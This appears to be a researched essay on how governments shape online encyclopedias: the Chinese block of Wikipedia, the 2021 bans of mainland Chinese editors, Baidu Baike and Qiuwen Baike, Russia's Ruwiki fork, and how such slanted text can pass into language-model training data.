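The Chinese government can stop most people in mainland China from reading Chinese Wikipedia, so it has never needed to take it over. It blocked the site and its police questioned some of the volunteers, while a Chinese company supplied an encyclopedia that complies with the censorship rules. In September 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation accused a group of mainland editors of infiltrating the Chinese edition. It is still unclear whether the state was involved with the group.

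### How China blocked Wikipedia

The government first blocked the Chinese edition in the summer of 2004. Fast Company's *The war over Chinese Wikipedia is a warning for the open internet* dates the block to June, on the eve of the fifteenth anniversary of the Tiananmen Square crackdown. *Shocking the Crowd* (2017), a study of how censorship affected the site's editors, dates it to July 2 through July 21. June is more likely because the anniversary falls on June 4, and the study may be a month off. A second block began on September 23, 2004, and lasted five days. A third began on October 19, 2005, without warning or explanation, and continued into 2006.

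For most of the next decade, mainland readers could open Chinese Wikipedia, but censors hid certain pages. In 2015 the Foundation moved its sites to HTTPS, which encrypts requests, so censors could see that someone was visiting Wikipedia but not which article they were reading. China then had to allow the whole site or block all of it. It blocked the entire Chinese edition, reportedly from May 19, 2015, according to OONI's *China is now blocking all language editions of Wikipedia*. OONI, the Open Observatory of Network Interference, collects tests that volunteers around the world run on their own internet connections. In its data, every other language edition became unreachable from April 25, 2019. The Foundation told BBC News it had received "no notice" (*Wikipedia blocked in China in all languages*, 2019).

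The block works in two layers. To open a site, a browser first looks up the site's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS). China's firewall answers lookups for Wikipedia with a false address. OONI tested this from abroad by sending lookups for more than 2,000 Wikipedia domain names to a machine in China that runs no DNS service, so any reply had to come from the censor. Replies came back even for doesnotexist.wikipedia.org, a name OONI had made up.

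A reader can get the true address through an encrypted lookup, but the second layer of blocking still applies. The browser sends the site's name unencrypted at the start of a secure connection, and the firewall cuts the connection if the name is Wikipedia's. The researchers showed this by connecting to an unrelated server, kernel.org, under Wikipedia's name, and the connection failed at once. When they contacted Wikipedia's own server under the name kernel.org, the connection went through.

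OONI found that the block covered wikipedia.org and the Chinese edition of Wikinews, but apparently no other Wikimedia site. The Foundation publishes its dumps on wikimedia.org, so in 2019 an AI developer in Beijing could probably still download Wikipedia's text, even though the site was blocked for ordinary readers there.

The block changed who writes the encyclopedia. Fast Company reports that mainland editors were the majority in 2014. By October 2016, according to *Shocking the Crowd*, they made up 20.9%, compared with 36.9% from Taiwan and 26.3% from Hong Kong. The two sources may count editors differently, but the edition clearly came to depend on people outside the mainland.

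Mainland editors who stayed had to use a VPN, a service that hides a user's location. Wikipedia blocks many VPN addresses because vandals use them too, so a mainland editor needs an exemption from an administrator, and a newcomer needs an administrator to open the account. The administrators who handled these requests had considerable influence over who could join from the mainland. Reading the site also carries some risk. In October 2020, police in Zhejiang province said they had arrested a man for using a VPN to read Wikipedia over several months.

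### The September 2021 bans

Mainland editors founded Wikimedians of Mainland China, or WMC, in 2017. It had about 300 members and organized through chat rooms, but the Foundation never recognized it. A longtime editor told Fast Company that WMC candidates won several administrator posts and some more powerful ones that summer, and that fake accounts cast unusual bursts of votes for pro-Beijing candidates. A Hong Kong editor named Kwong told Global Voices (*A veteran Hong Kong Wikipedia editor*, 2021) that by 2019 no one known to be skeptical of Beijing had won election as an administrator.

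In July 2021 Hong Kong Free Press published screenshots from a WMC chat room. After someone posted contact details for the Hong Kong authorities, a member using the name Walter Grassroot wrote, "Just report the Hong Kong editors." The city's national security law had been in force for a year, so this was a serious threat. The Wikipedia editor with that name denied writing the message. A leader of the Hong Kong volunteers told Fast Company that he knew of no police action that followed.

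On September 13 the Foundation banned seven people from all its sites. They included Walter Grassroot and a founding member of WMC known as Techyan. The Foundation also removed the administrator rights of twelve others and warned another twelve for canvassing, which means recruiting voters for wiki elections outside the wiki. Fast Company estimates that the edition lost a third of its administrators. In the previous nine years the Foundation had banned 86 people across all its projects, usually one at a time.

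Maggie Dennis, the Foundation vice president responsible for trust and safety, gave two main reasons for the bans. She said the Foundation had found "infiltration" of its systems, including elected posts and positions with access to personal information, and that some users had been physically harmed. The Next Web's *Why Wikimedia banned seven Chinese based editors for ‘infiltration’* (2021) quotes the Foundation as saying editors were promoting "the aims of China, as interpreted through whatever filters they may bring to bear".

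Many people took this to mean that the editors were government agents, but Dennis told Fast Company that the Foundation had no evidence the government was behind them. An anonymous mainland editor interviewed in *Behind Chinese Wikipedia user ban* (Lam, 2021) understood "infiltration" to mean damage to the community's self-government that its members could no longer repair. That is close to what happened on Croatian Wikipedia.

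The Foundation published very little evidence, citing privacy, and accounts of the harm conflict. Lam quotes the Foundation as blaming the harm on the exposure of personal information to users in mainland China, but Hong Kong Free Press reports that Dennis did not believe such information had leaked. The best public evidence comes from Fast Company, which reported that three WMC members beat up a fourth after a meetup in Beijing in January 2018. The victim had told Taiwanese volunteers that Techyan planned to meet Foundation officials in San Francisco, and had revealed that police had questioned two WMC members. Techyan said he could "barely" remember the incident, but he told colleagues that the man had stopped editing for a while.

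Nobody has published case studies of Chinese Wikipedia articles like the expert's studies of Croatian ones, so it is hard to say how much the group changed the encyclopedia's text. The Foundation had no fluent Mandarin speaker on its trust-and-safety staff during the investigation, though it could have relied on volunteers or translators.

The known disputes mostly concern Hong Kong, such as whether to call people at a rally protesters or rioters. Hong Kong police raided the newspaper Apple Daily and arrested its publisher, which gave pro-Beijing editors new grounds for challenging it as a source. Walter Grassroot temporarily deleted every citation of the paper, and administrators later blamed a bot. Patrollers can restore deleted citations, but Wikipedia's rules let editors write only what reliable sources have published. A government that closes newspapers can therefore limit what an encyclopedia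 can cover without editing it, as a senior Hong Kong editor pointed out to Hong Kong Free Press.

### The banned group's reply

WMC called the bans political suppression. In a letter titled "Let go of fantasies, prepare to struggle", it said that the Foundation had no solid evidence, had not heard the accused, and had trusted complaints from people who might support independence for Hong Kong or Taiwan. It compared the canvassing charge to the false claims of vote-rigging in the 2020 American election. A WMC insider told the Global Times, a state-run tabloid, that most of the editors affected were pro-Beijing or "okay-with-Beijing", and argued that their removal would leave few administrators willing to oppose "anti-China" editors (*Wikipedia’s neutrality ‘hugely impaired’ after ban on Chinese mainland users*, 2021).

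An administrator who lost his post made a calmer case in The Signpost's *I've been desysopped* (2021). He wrote that he patrolled new articles, stayed away from contested ones, and was never given a reason for his removal or a chance to appeal. He asked how administrators could endanger anyone without a checkuser's access to personal data. He also wrote that most of those removed had been elected years earlier, and that nobody had called those elections rigged at the time. After the bans, new mainland editors waited weeks for someone to open their accounts.

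His point about personal data is fair, and the Foundation had withdrawn checkuser powers from the whole edition in 2018. But administrators can still block opponents and unblock friends, which is enough to bias an encyclopedia. In *Wikimedians of Mainland China were warned*, published in the same newspaper, the editors 1233 and Chan (2021) argue that the group had ignored earlier bans and warnings, and that canvassing had defeated attempts to hold Techyan to account. 1233 was hardly neutral, having tried to get Techyan's conduct reviewed and then been labeled "pro-Hong Kong independence" by WMC members. But after the bans, a large majority of voters on Chinese Wikipedia also voted to remove links to WMC's websites.

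Techyan argued that Beijing could not infiltrate a third of the administrators, who need at least 3,000 edits and must win an election, but Dennis had not alleged such infiltration. Fast Company concludes that the banned editors acted mostly for personal reasons: they enjoyed their influence, and a pro-Beijing stance made them less likely to attract police attention. This explanation fits the evidence better than a state plan does. In 2016 two media scholars in China did recommend that party leaders train citizens to become Wikipedia administrators, but nobody has shown that the party acted on the recommendation.

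The evidence of abuse is fairly strong overall but much weaker for some of the twelve administrators. Because the Foundation published little of that evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether it punished innocent people along with guilty ones.

### Pressure on editors

The police did put some pressure on Chinese volunteers, questioning two WMC members about a planned meetup, and organizers canceled two meetings as a result. WMC administrators later tried to suppress discussion of the incident on the wiki. Techyan nevertheless told The Signpost (2021) that police had not arrested or harassed anyone in the mainland for their activities on Wikipedia. The mainland editor Lam interviewed had not heard of anyone getting in trouble for what they wrote, but had heard of threats over Wikipedia-related activities. The authorities had also summoned a company for working with Wikipedia.

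That editor described a more common effect. People in the mainland, and increasingly in Hong Kong and Taiwan, had become extremely careful in political discussions because someone might save their words and use them later. When a frightened editor leaves out a true sentence, patrollers have no edit to revert. Revision histories also give informers a dated record of everything an account has written.

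Saudi Arabia went much further, arresting two administrators of Arabic Wikipedia, Osama Khalid and Ziyad al-Sofiani, on the same day in September 2020. The charges included "swaying public opinion", according to Democracy for the Arab World Now (DAWN), a Washington human rights group. Both men had edited articles about imprisoned activists and dissidents, according to PEN America's *Ziyad Al-Sofiani*. The Siasat Daily's *Saudi govt agents infiltrated Wikipedia, sentenced two to prison* reports that a court gave Khalid five years and al-Sofiani eight, but in The Times of Israel's *Activists say Saudi government ‘infiltrated’ Wikipedia, jailed two admins*, DAWN's research director later put Khalid's term at 32 years. Al-Sofiani got out in March 2025. In December 2022 the Foundation banned sixteen users, and TechSpot quotes its finding that several had "close connections with external parties"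 and had edited together to serve them. DAWN and SMEX, a Beirut digital rights group, then said that the Saudi government had infiltrated Wikipedia by recruiting its top administrators in the country. Euronews (2023) reports that they relied on interviews with sources close to the site and to the jailed men. The Foundation did not accept their whole account, and it told The Signpost (2023) that the bans were unrelated to the 2020 arrests. The imprisonment is well established, but outsiders can't check the sources for the recruitment claim.

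### Baidu Baike

Baidu, the company behind China's main search engine, launched its online encyclopedia, Baidu Baike, in April 2006, during the third block. Trokhymovych and colleagues describe it as an encyclopedia whose content follows government requirements. Baidu's chief scientist, William Chang, said in 2008 that China had no reason to use Wikipedia, since it was "very natural for China to make its own products." By 2020 Baidu Baike had about 130 million page views a day, according to TechNode's *Bytedance is pushing further into search with wiki rebrand* (2020). Its closest Chinese rival had 8.6 million. Baidu Baike reached 30 million articles in 2025.

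Registered users write most of Baidu Baike's text, as on Wikipedia, but Baidu reviews edits before publishing them. Rejected edits never become public, so outsiders cannot count or read them.

Baidu has strong legal reasons to filter content strictly. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how chatbots answer questions about Taiwan's status, cites China's 2017 Cybersecurity Law and 2020 rules on online content, which require companies to filter what they publish and penalize them if they don't. A company in this position will probably remove more than an official would have asked for, and users who have seen their edits disappear will learn not to submit similar ones, so the government can get the text it wants without reading most of it.

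This makes particular acts of censorship hard to prove. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, looked for gaps in content in *Who's the Boss?* (2013) by matching thousands of Chinese Wikipedia articles with their counterparts on Baidu Baike and Hudong, another Chinese encyclopedia. But such a comparison can't show whether a passage is missing from Baidu Baike because a reviewer deleted it, an editor was cautious, or people weren't interested in the subject.

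### Qiuwen Baike

Techyan and other banned editors built their own encyclopedia, Qiuwen Baike, from Chinese Wikipedia's text. It opened to readers in April 2022 and to editors in June 2023. Techyan told Fast Company that the site would need a company to get government approval, and mentioned talks with a Chinese technology giant. A subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, denied that ByteDance was the partner. Wikipedia's article *Qiuwen Baike* names a company in the city of Wuxi as the owner.

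The founders copied about three-quarters of Chinese Wikipedia's articles. They removed material on the 1989 Tiananmen protests, the internment camps in Xinjiang and the banned religious movement Falun Gong. The site's policy promises an objective point of view "based on Chinese values".

Software does some of the rewriting. The documentation for *Qiuwen Baike bot* openly lists its tasks: deleting "illegal" references and the flags of the Taiwan authorities, and "correcting" wording about Taiwan, Hong Kong, politics and the Cultural Revolution. Such a bot can apply an official vocabulary to hundreds of thousands of articles without an editor reading any of them. A rewritten article may differ from the original in only a few words.

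Qiuwen Baike runs on the same kind of wiki software as Wikipedia, but its owners have restricted many of the tools outsiders would need to check it. Readers can open the list of recent changes only if they have verified a mainland phone number or have an established account. Only patrollers and higher ranks can open the category pages, which group articles by subject. The server also blocks automated programs that do not identify themselves in a way the site accepts, officially to keep out malicious visitors. These barriers limit what a casual crawler can copy into a training set, but they also make it harder for researchers to measure what the site has changed.

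### The Yang and Roberts experiment

In 2021 Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, tested whether software trained on Baidu Baike learns different political associations than software trained on Chinese Wikipedia does. They used word embeddings, which represent each word as a long list of numbers called a vector. A program reads a large body of text and adjusts the vectors until words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. If writers often mention democracy in connection with disorder, the vectors for "democracy" and "chaos" move closer together.

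The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A value of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means that the words have little to do with each other. Researchers can't compare the vector for "democracy" in one set directly with the vector for the same word in another, because each training run settles on its own arbitrary coordinates. They can compare how close the word lies to positive and negative words within each set. A simple score is

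score(word) = average similarity to positive words − average similarity to negative words

As an invented example, suppose that "democracy" has an average similarity of 0.30 to positive words and 0.20 to negative ones in the first set, so its score is 0.10. In the second set the averages are 0.22 and 0.27, so the score is −0.05. A researcher can find such a difference in attitude without reading any articles.

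Yang and Roberts compared how the two encyclopedias' embeddings associated adjectives with political subjects, including democracy, freedom, equality, collective action, and people and events in Chinese history. The associations were very different. In an example from Fast Company, "democracy" was closer to "stability" in the Wikipedia embeddings and closer to "chaos" in the Baidu Baike ones.

Yang and Roberts then tested whether the difference mattered in practice. They used each set of embeddings to build sentiment classifiers, which sort text into positive and negative, for news headlines. People use such programs to summarize news or track opinion. The choice of encyclopedia affected how the classifiers judged the same political headlines. A developer who checked only overall accuracy could easily miss the problem, because most headlines in an ordinary test have nothing to do with democracy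 or the Communist Party.

The experiment cannot isolate censorship as the cause. Chinese Wikipedia's editors come largely from Taiwan and Hong Kong, so the two encyclopedias would probably describe democracy differently even if Baidu deleted nothing. China's block of Wikipedia helped create that imbalance by driving mainland editors away, so government policy shaped both encyclopedias. Sincere patriotism, fear and Baidu's reviewers could all contribute to the slant in Baidu Baike's text, and a developer who trains on that text gets the slant whatever its cause.

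The experiment used an older type of embedding that gives each word a single vector regardless of the sentence. Current language models represent words according to context and are trained mostly on ordinary web pages. The experiment shows that a difference between two reference works can carry over into a program's judgments, but it does not estimate how much Baidu Baike affects chatbots today. A 2026 study in Nature examines a related question using state media and modern models, and China now has a standard for training data.

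Current Chinese chatbots avoid some political subjects, but an encyclopedia may not be the reason. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They counted outright refusals separately from answers that left out or played down important facts, and found both across the models, mostly in ways that matched each company's home audience. Some of this behavior comes from filters on a company's servers. But *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* describes research by Naseh and colleagues (2025) on DeepSeek's R1 model that points to training as well, since the censorship also appeared in models trained on R1's answers. The developers may have added it deliberately in the later stages of training, which would make the corpus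 largely irrelevant.

On January 30, 2026, Baidu launched BaiduWiki, which uses AI to translate selected Baidu Baike articles into English, French, Spanish, Russian and Japanese. Two days later the site had more than a million articles, according to Wikipedia's article *BaiduWiki*. A filter that keeps only English text will drop the Chinese original but keep an English translation. If the translations keep the omissions made by Baidu Baike's reviewers, those omissions can now enter corpora whose developers never meant to include a Chinese encyclopedia.

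## Ruwiki, Russia's edited copy of Wikipedia

The owners of Qiuwen Baike have made it hard for outsiders to measure what they changed. Changes are easier to measure in Ruwiki, a copy of Russian Wikipedia that opened in June 2023, because researchers can compare its articles with the originals. Two teams have done so, and the share of changed articles one team found was fifteen times the share the other found. Ruwiki's founder has also announced a plan to train language models on the edited text.

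### Pressure on Russian Wikipedia

Roskomnadzor, Russia's internet regulator, added Wikipedia to its register in 2012 and can therefore block the site without a further decision, according to *Encyclopedia in the service of the Kremlin* (2024), a report from the Polish-funded broadcaster Belsat. The authorities have mostly used fines instead. By April 2024 they had fined Wikipedia 16 times, about $319,000 in total, for refusing to remove material. Most of the cases that Belsat lists were about the war in Ukraine, including articles on the killings in Bucha and the destruction of the drama theater in Mariupol. Another was about the lyrics of the song "Kill the Cop".

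Small fines have little effect on a foundation based in San Francisco, but the Russian government can more easily put pressure on volunteers who live in Russia. Stas Kozlovsky headed Wikimedia RU, the nonprofit that supported Russian Wikipedia. Kolbe, Bri and colleagues (2024) report in *Censorship and wikiwashing looming over RuWiki* that he had to resign as an associate professor at Moscow State University and that the government put him on its list of "foreign agents". In December 2023 he announced that Wikimedia RU would dissolve.

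In November 2026, the Prosecutor General's Office warned the Wikimedia Foundation that it might declare the foundation an "undesirable organisation", and accused it of a campaign to destabilize Russia. The office gave no evidence, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia warns it could ban Wikimedia as ‘undesirable organisation’* (2026). The label would bar the foundation from running programs or distributing anything in Russia, and the authorities would block its websites.

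The status could also expose volunteers to prosecution. It makes any link to the organization a crime, according to Mediazona's *Citation incoming* (2026), and Meduza's *Wikipedia editors in Russia could face prosecution* (2026) applies this to Wikipedia's editors. Russians living abroad would also be at risk. Someone in Moscow might commit an offense by reverting vandalism, and Russian Wikipedia could come to depend on editors outside the country, as the Chinese edition already does.

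### Medeyko's fork

In April 2023 Valery Fadeyev, who heads the Presidential Human Rights Council, called for a national equivalent of Wikipedia and suggested blocking the original. A month later Vladimir Medeyko announced one. He was then the director of Wikimedia RU and had worked on Russian Wikipedia for about 20 years. The members of Wikimedia RU replaced him with Kozlovsky, and the Wikimedia Foundation banned him from all its sites.

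Medeyko's team started with about 1.9 million finished articles from Russian Wikipedia and copied editions in minority languages such as Bashkir and Tatar. The name "Ruwiki" also came from Russian Wikipedia, whose editors used it for their own site. Ruwiki officially launched on January 15, 2024, after a test period.

Medeyko promised paid editors and none of the quarrels that volunteers have. He openly tied the edits to Russian law, telling Novaya Gazeta Europe, "Ruwiki is a Russian organisation, and Russia has its own laws." He said that adapting an article to those laws begins with "deleting everything that raises even the slightest doubt" and that lawyers come in later. In 2024 visitors could edit articles on uncontroversial subjects, but the pages on Vladimir Putin, Alexei Navalny and the invasion of Ukraine were locked.

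Medeyko has been much less open about money. He says that serious investors support the project but that he isn't authorized to name them, and he insists that "this is not state money". *Russian Wiki-fork flails, failing readers and editors*, a Signpost article by a volunteer named Victoria, summarizes an investigation that linked the funding to Yury Kovalchuk, a media owner close to Putin, and estimated it at 2 billion rubles, or about $22 million. The monitoring project Wikiganda has pointed to VTB, a large state-owned bank. Medeyko's denial may be literally true if the backer is Kovalchuk, who is a private businessman, but it would be false if the money came from VTB. Nobody has confirmed either account, but the project has had enough backing to advertise on billboards in several large cities and to have a train in its colors run on the Moscow metro for six months.

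Medeyko also planned to use Ruwiki's text to train language models, as Trokhymovych and colleagues point out. He told the Russian news site Lenta.ru about the plan in June 2023, the month the test version opened.

### Matching each page to its last shared version

Directly comparing the two encyclopedias would be misleading because both keep changing. If a volunteer updates a town's population on Wikipedia after Ruwiki copied the article, the two articles differ even though nobody at Ruwiki has edited its copy. Trokhymovych and colleagues avoided this problem by using version numbers from the wiki software that both sites used. The software numbers every saved version of a page and records the number of the version before it. Ruwiki kept these numbers when it copied the articles.

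The researchers took the titles of about 1.9 million articles from a June 2023 dump of Russian Wikipedia and followed the same procedure for each:

1. They took the latest Ruwiki version and looked for its pair of numbers in Wikipedia's history of the article. If Wikipedia had the same version, Ruwiki's editors had not changed the page.
2. If Wikipedia did not have it, they went back through Ruwiki's history to the most recent version that both sites had.
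3. They compared that last shared version with Ruwiki's latest one. Every difference was then Ruwiki's doing.

Software listed the sentences that Ruwiki's editors had inserted or deleted. When an inserted sentence closely resembled a deleted one, the software treated the two as one rewritten sentence.

If a passage is in the last version that Ruwiki and Wikipedia shared but is missing from Ruwiki, someone at Ruwiki removed it. Citizen Lab had no shared version to compare Baidu Baike against.

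The data cover May to September 2023. Of 1,925,452 pages, 97.33% were exact copies. Ruwiki's editors had changed 33,664 pages (1.75%), and Ruwiki had deleted or restricted access to another 17,745 (0.92%). The editors had altered the text itself in a little over half of the changed pages, and only references, images, tags or formatting in the rest.

The changed pages were popular, drawing about 14.2% of all page views on Russian Wikipedia. Those with altered text drew 9.6%. These are views of the originals, so they show which subjects Russian readers look up, but don't measure how many people saw Ruwiki's versions. Wikipedia's editors reverted edits to the changed pages almost twice as often as edits to other pages, which suggests people were already fighting over them. Ruwiki's editors changed 77.5% of pages linked to both Ukraine and Russia.

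To sort the changes by subject, the researchers had a language model, GPT-4o mini, summarize each edit in 40 words or fewer. They converted the summaries into vectors, grouped similar ones together, and had the model name each group. Three groups account for about 44% of the edits they classified:

- 24.19% moved places in occupied Ukraine to Russia, for example by putting villages in the "Donetsk People's Republic".
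- 11.24% changed the terms for the war, replacing words such as "invasion".
- 8.23% altered statements about sanctions, usually by removing the reason for them.

Much of the remainder was routine maintenance, such as labels on articles about medicines and a correction to the broadcast time of a quiz show. The percentages are approximate. The same model summarized the edits, named the groups, judged whether each edit fitted its group and reassigned those that did not. By the model's own assessment, 78% of the edits fitted at first and 92% did after the reassignment.

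### Who makes the edits

In August 2023, 53% of Ruwiki's edits fell on weekdays between 8:00 and 17:00 UTC, compared with 40% on Russian Wikipedia. Ruwiki's editors also did very little at weekends. Trokhymovych and colleagues suggest that many of them were paid workers, though they add that Wikipedia's editors may be spread over more time zones. Medeyko's promise of paid editors makes paid work the much more likely explanation.

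The independent Russian outlet Mediazona later found a stronger pattern, with the vast majority of edits made during weekday working hours, according to The Economist's *The Kremlin is rewriting Wikipedia*. The earlier figure of 53% may be lower partly because it covered 8:00 to 17:00 UTC, which is 11 a.m. to 8 p.m. in Moscow and misses the start of the working day. In an early summary of *The Anatomy of Censorship and Propaganda*, Durante, Zhuravskaya and colleagues (2025) also found that Ruwiki had far fewer contributors than Wikipedia and that each made more edits.

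A few accounts did much of the political editing. Novaya Gazeta Europe traced many deletions to one called Beginner6767, which started in late June 2023 and removed material from several articles a day, including links to independent news outlets. Another account, Vakha87, cut prisoners' descriptions of torture. Reporters could find these accounts because Ruwiki had copied Wikipedia's practice of recording who changed what. Its managers seem to have noticed that such records expose deletions. The Economist reports that earlier versions of the site showed how many characters editors had removed from an article, such as 205,000 from the one on freedom of speech in Russia, but that recent versions hide these counts.

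### What reframing looks like

Ruwiki's editors rarely delete a whole article. More often they keep the subject and most of the text but change what a reader will conclude. The table compares four articles with their originals. Trokhymovych and colleagues translated the first two examples, Novaya Gazeta Europe supplied the third, and Belsat described the fourth.

| Article | Russian Wikipedia | Ruwiki |
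|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Samokish, a Russian under sanctions | "Due to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, he is under international sanctions" of the EU, the US, Britain and others | "He is on the sanctions list" of the same countries |
| Zburevsky Kut, a bay in the Dnipro delta | In "Kherson region, Ukraine" | In "Kherson region of Russia" |
| *Navalny*, a 2022 documentary | Calls Alexei Navalny a "politician" | Calls him a "blogger" |
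| The Crocus City Hall attack near Moscow, March 2024 | Opens with the claim of responsibility by the Afghan branch of Islamic State, and leaves Russian accusations against Ukraine to the end | Emphasizes a Ukrainian connection, and treats Islamic State's role as an unconfirmed report popular in Western media |

The Samokish edit would be very hard to catch by checking facts, because the Ruwiki sentence is true. He is on those lists, but a reader no longer learns why. The editors also removed the article from the category for people sanctioned over the conflict. Only a comparison with the original shows these changes.

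The bay in the Dnipro delta is different because the new sentence is false under international law. But the edit is only three or four words in an otherwise accurate article about a lake.

Reframing also attracts less notice than removal. The Soviet publisher's letter about the Beria pages drew every subscriber's attention to them. Readers will probably suspect something if an article is missing, but a fluent article on the Crocus City Hall attack gives them little reason to look for another account. Ruwiki deletes articles when no acceptable version seems possible. For example, it has no article on "Putin khuylo!", an obscene chant about the president that began among Ukrainian football fans.

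### Twenty months after the fork

The second comparison, by four economists, appears in the full version of *The Anatomy of Censorship and Propaganda* (Zhuravskaya, Matter and colleagues, 2026). They compared the two encyclopedias in early 2025, twenty months after the split, and found at least some change in 27% of articles and heavy editing in 2.8%. Ruwiki had deleted only 0.14%. An earlier draft had lower counts of changed articles, which Hergueux (2025) listed in his conference discussion slides, *Comment on The Anatomy of Censorship and Propaganda*.

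| | Trokhymovych and colleagues | Draft discussed by Hergueux | Zhuravskaya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | May–September 2023 | Before January 2025 | Early 2025 |
| Changed articles | 33,664 (1.75%) | 134,060 (about 7%) | 27% |
| Heavily edited | Not measured | 28,118 (about 1.5%) | 2.8% |
| Deleted | 17,745 (0.92%), including restricted pages | 2,385 (about 0.12%) | 0.14% |

Time explains part of the difference, because Trokhymovych and colleagues studied Ruwiki when it was a few months old, and its staff have kept editing it since. But the share of changed articles nearly quadrupled between the draft and the final version of the same study, which is probably too large an increase for a later snapshot alone to explain. The team may well have also widened its definition of a change. "At least some change" can include a corrected date, a new template or an update after an election,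 and such edits accumulate in any encyclopedia that people maintain.

To account for ordinary updating, the economists used Wikipedia as its own placebo group. They measured how far its articles had drifted from their earlier versions without any government's involvement, and compared Ruwiki's changes with that baseline. The baseline serves the same purpose as the last shared version, but it works on averages, whereas Trokhymovych and colleagues could attribute each difference to a particular edit.

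The deletion figures, by contrast, fall from 0.92% to about 0.14%. The earlier figure includes pages that Ruwiki had only restricted, so the two are not strictly comparable. Ruwiki may also have restored some pages. Medeyko said his method was to delete anything doubtful and consult lawyers afterward, which would lead to many removals in the first months and some rewritten articles later.

The share of articles that Ruwiki has slanted probably lies between these two figures. The 27% includes harmless edits, while the 2.8% misses short changes, such as the few words it takes to move a bay from Ukraine to Russia. Finding the true share would mean judging the content of each edit.

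Zhuravskaya and colleagues examined the content of the changes, using a language model and statistical analysis of the words Ruwiki's editors had added and removed. They found three main subjects: Russia's standing in the world, domestic politics and culture. Ruwiki justifies Russia's past and present wars, plays down human-rights abuses, and promotes traditional values in articles on gender, family life, law and even psychology. Trokhymovych and colleagues probably underestimated the cultural part of the rewriting. They put just 0.48% of edits in a group on gay and transgender subjects, though another 11.77% went into a mixed group that included warning labels on articles about pornography. They gave each edit only one label, and the gay and transgender group was their least accurate, with only 1.6% of its edits fitting the description at first.

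The economists also compared Ruwiki's articles on modern history with Russia's official high-school textbooks. The revisions had moved the articles closer to the textbooks, which is good evidence of the direction of the changes as well as their number. On sensitive subjects, the rewriting also made articles harder to read, which the economists interpret as a drawback of ideological control. The drawback is small, however, because schoolchildren and officials who must use Ruwiki will tolerate clumsy writing, and crawlers will still collect it.

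### The case for Ruwiki

Ruwiki's defenders say that Wikipedia was already slanted. Medeyko told Novaya Gazeta Europe that Wikipedia had problems with "reliability and neutrality" that had grown since the war began. After the prosecutors' warning, RT's Russian site quoted a member of parliament, Anton Nemkin, as saying that Wikipedia had stopped being neutral long ago. He argued that in an information conflict, any large resource that shapes what millions of people think about history and politics becomes a tool of influence.

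The news agency FederalPress extended the argument to AI on November 27, 2026, in an article whose headline accuses Wikipedia of rewriting Russian history and poisoning AI. The article reports that Russian historians are alarmed by falsehoods in Wikipedia's coverage of the Second World War and by whole invented eras in its foreign-language editions. It presents these as especially dangerous now that neural networks train on Wikipedia, and cites experts who want Russia to build "sovereign" sources of knowledge.

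Some of this is correct. Nationalists ran Croatian Wikipedia for years, so a language edition can go badly wrong. The invented eras are probably a reference to an editor of Chinese Wikipedia who made up large parts of medieval Russian history until a novelist exposed the hoax in 2022. Russian Wikipedia is also biased in places, and not always against the Kremlin. Kolbe and colleagues describe reports that several Russian billionaires had tried to remove mentions of Putin from articles about themselves. Both comparison studies use Wikipedia's text as their baseline, so they measure how much Ruwiki differs from Wikipedia and cannot show that Wikipedia was right.

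The argument is much weaker as a defense of what Ruwiki's editors did. Someone correcting a biased article would add the missing evidence and let other people check it. Ruwiki's editors locked the most disputed pages, removed Ukrainian government websites from the references more often than almost any other source, and added Russian government ones. The Economist reports that they also rewrote the article on the Katyn massacre of 1940, in which the Soviet secret police shot nearly 22,000 Polish officers, to cast doubt on the archive documents that prove it. Moscow itself admitted responsibility in 1990, so an editor who wanted to make Wikipedia more accurate would have had no reason to change that passage.

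Medeyko's editors remove what might break the law, and he does not describe accuracy as the test for removal. The law can forbid true statements as well as false ones.

### Few readers so far

Ruwiki has struggled to attract readers. In mid-2025, Victoria compared a month of searches on Yandex, Russia's largest search engine, and found 35,336 for "RuWiki" and 5,523,689 for "Wikipedia", 156 times as many. These counts are only a rough guide to readership, since most visitors reach an encyclopedia by searching for a subject. "Ruwiki" is also an old nickname for Russian Wikipedia, so some of the 35,336 searches may have been for the original.

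The audience may have grown since. In an August 2026 interview with the newspaper Kommersant, Medeyko discussed a rise to 13 million users. That figure is Ruwiki's own, and it counts users, so it cannot be compared directly with the 334 million monthly visits from Russia that Belsat reports for Wikipedia.

Another official rival to Wikipedia, an electronic edition of the Great Russian Encyclopedia, did worse. Putin suggested replacing Wikipedia with it in 2019. Specialists wrote each article, and the state funded the project until 2024. A year later, according to Victoria, the encyclopedia was no longer online. Its editors had needed decades and a steady budget to produce their articles, while Ruwiki's editors started with 1.9 million and had to rewrite only those that caused trouble. Copying is so much cheaper that other governments will probably prefer it.

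The government could still improve Ruwiki's position by blocking Wikipedia. Artem Kozlyuk, who heads the internet-freedom group Roskomsvoboda, told Belsat that only 20% to 30% of users would leave Wikipedia after a block. He also expected that schools and government offices would have to switch.

Ruwiki may already have weakened Bashkir Wikipedia, one of the editions it copied. The Bashkir edition's active editors fell by 29%, and an anonymous source in Russia told Victoria that several of the most productive had left for paid work at Ruwiki. The Russian and Tatar editions declined only modestly, in line with other mature Wikipedias. Hergueux suggested in his slides that a government unable to manipulate Wikipedia directly might hurt it by drawing away its contributors and readers, and he urged the economists to test for this. In a small-language edition, losing a few editors can leave hundreds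 of pages unpatrolled.

### Whether machines read it

Ruwiki's low readership would matter less if language models were trained on it, because training does not weight pages by how many people visit them. Medeyko's plan dates from 2023, but no Russian developer seems to have said publicly that it has trained a model on Ruwiki.

Developers reveal too little for outsiders to rule out that their models were trained on Ruwiki. *GigaChat Family* (2025), a technical report on models from the state-controlled bank Sber, says that two Russian competitors, YandexGPT and Cotype, "lack transparency regarding their training methodologies". Sber has an obvious interest in saying so, but the complaint seems fair. Medeyko also discussed cooperation with Yandex in the Kommersant interview. Yandex makes both YandexGPT and the search engine, so cooperation could mean training data, but it could equally mean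 better placement in search results or using Ruwiki as a source for retrieval.

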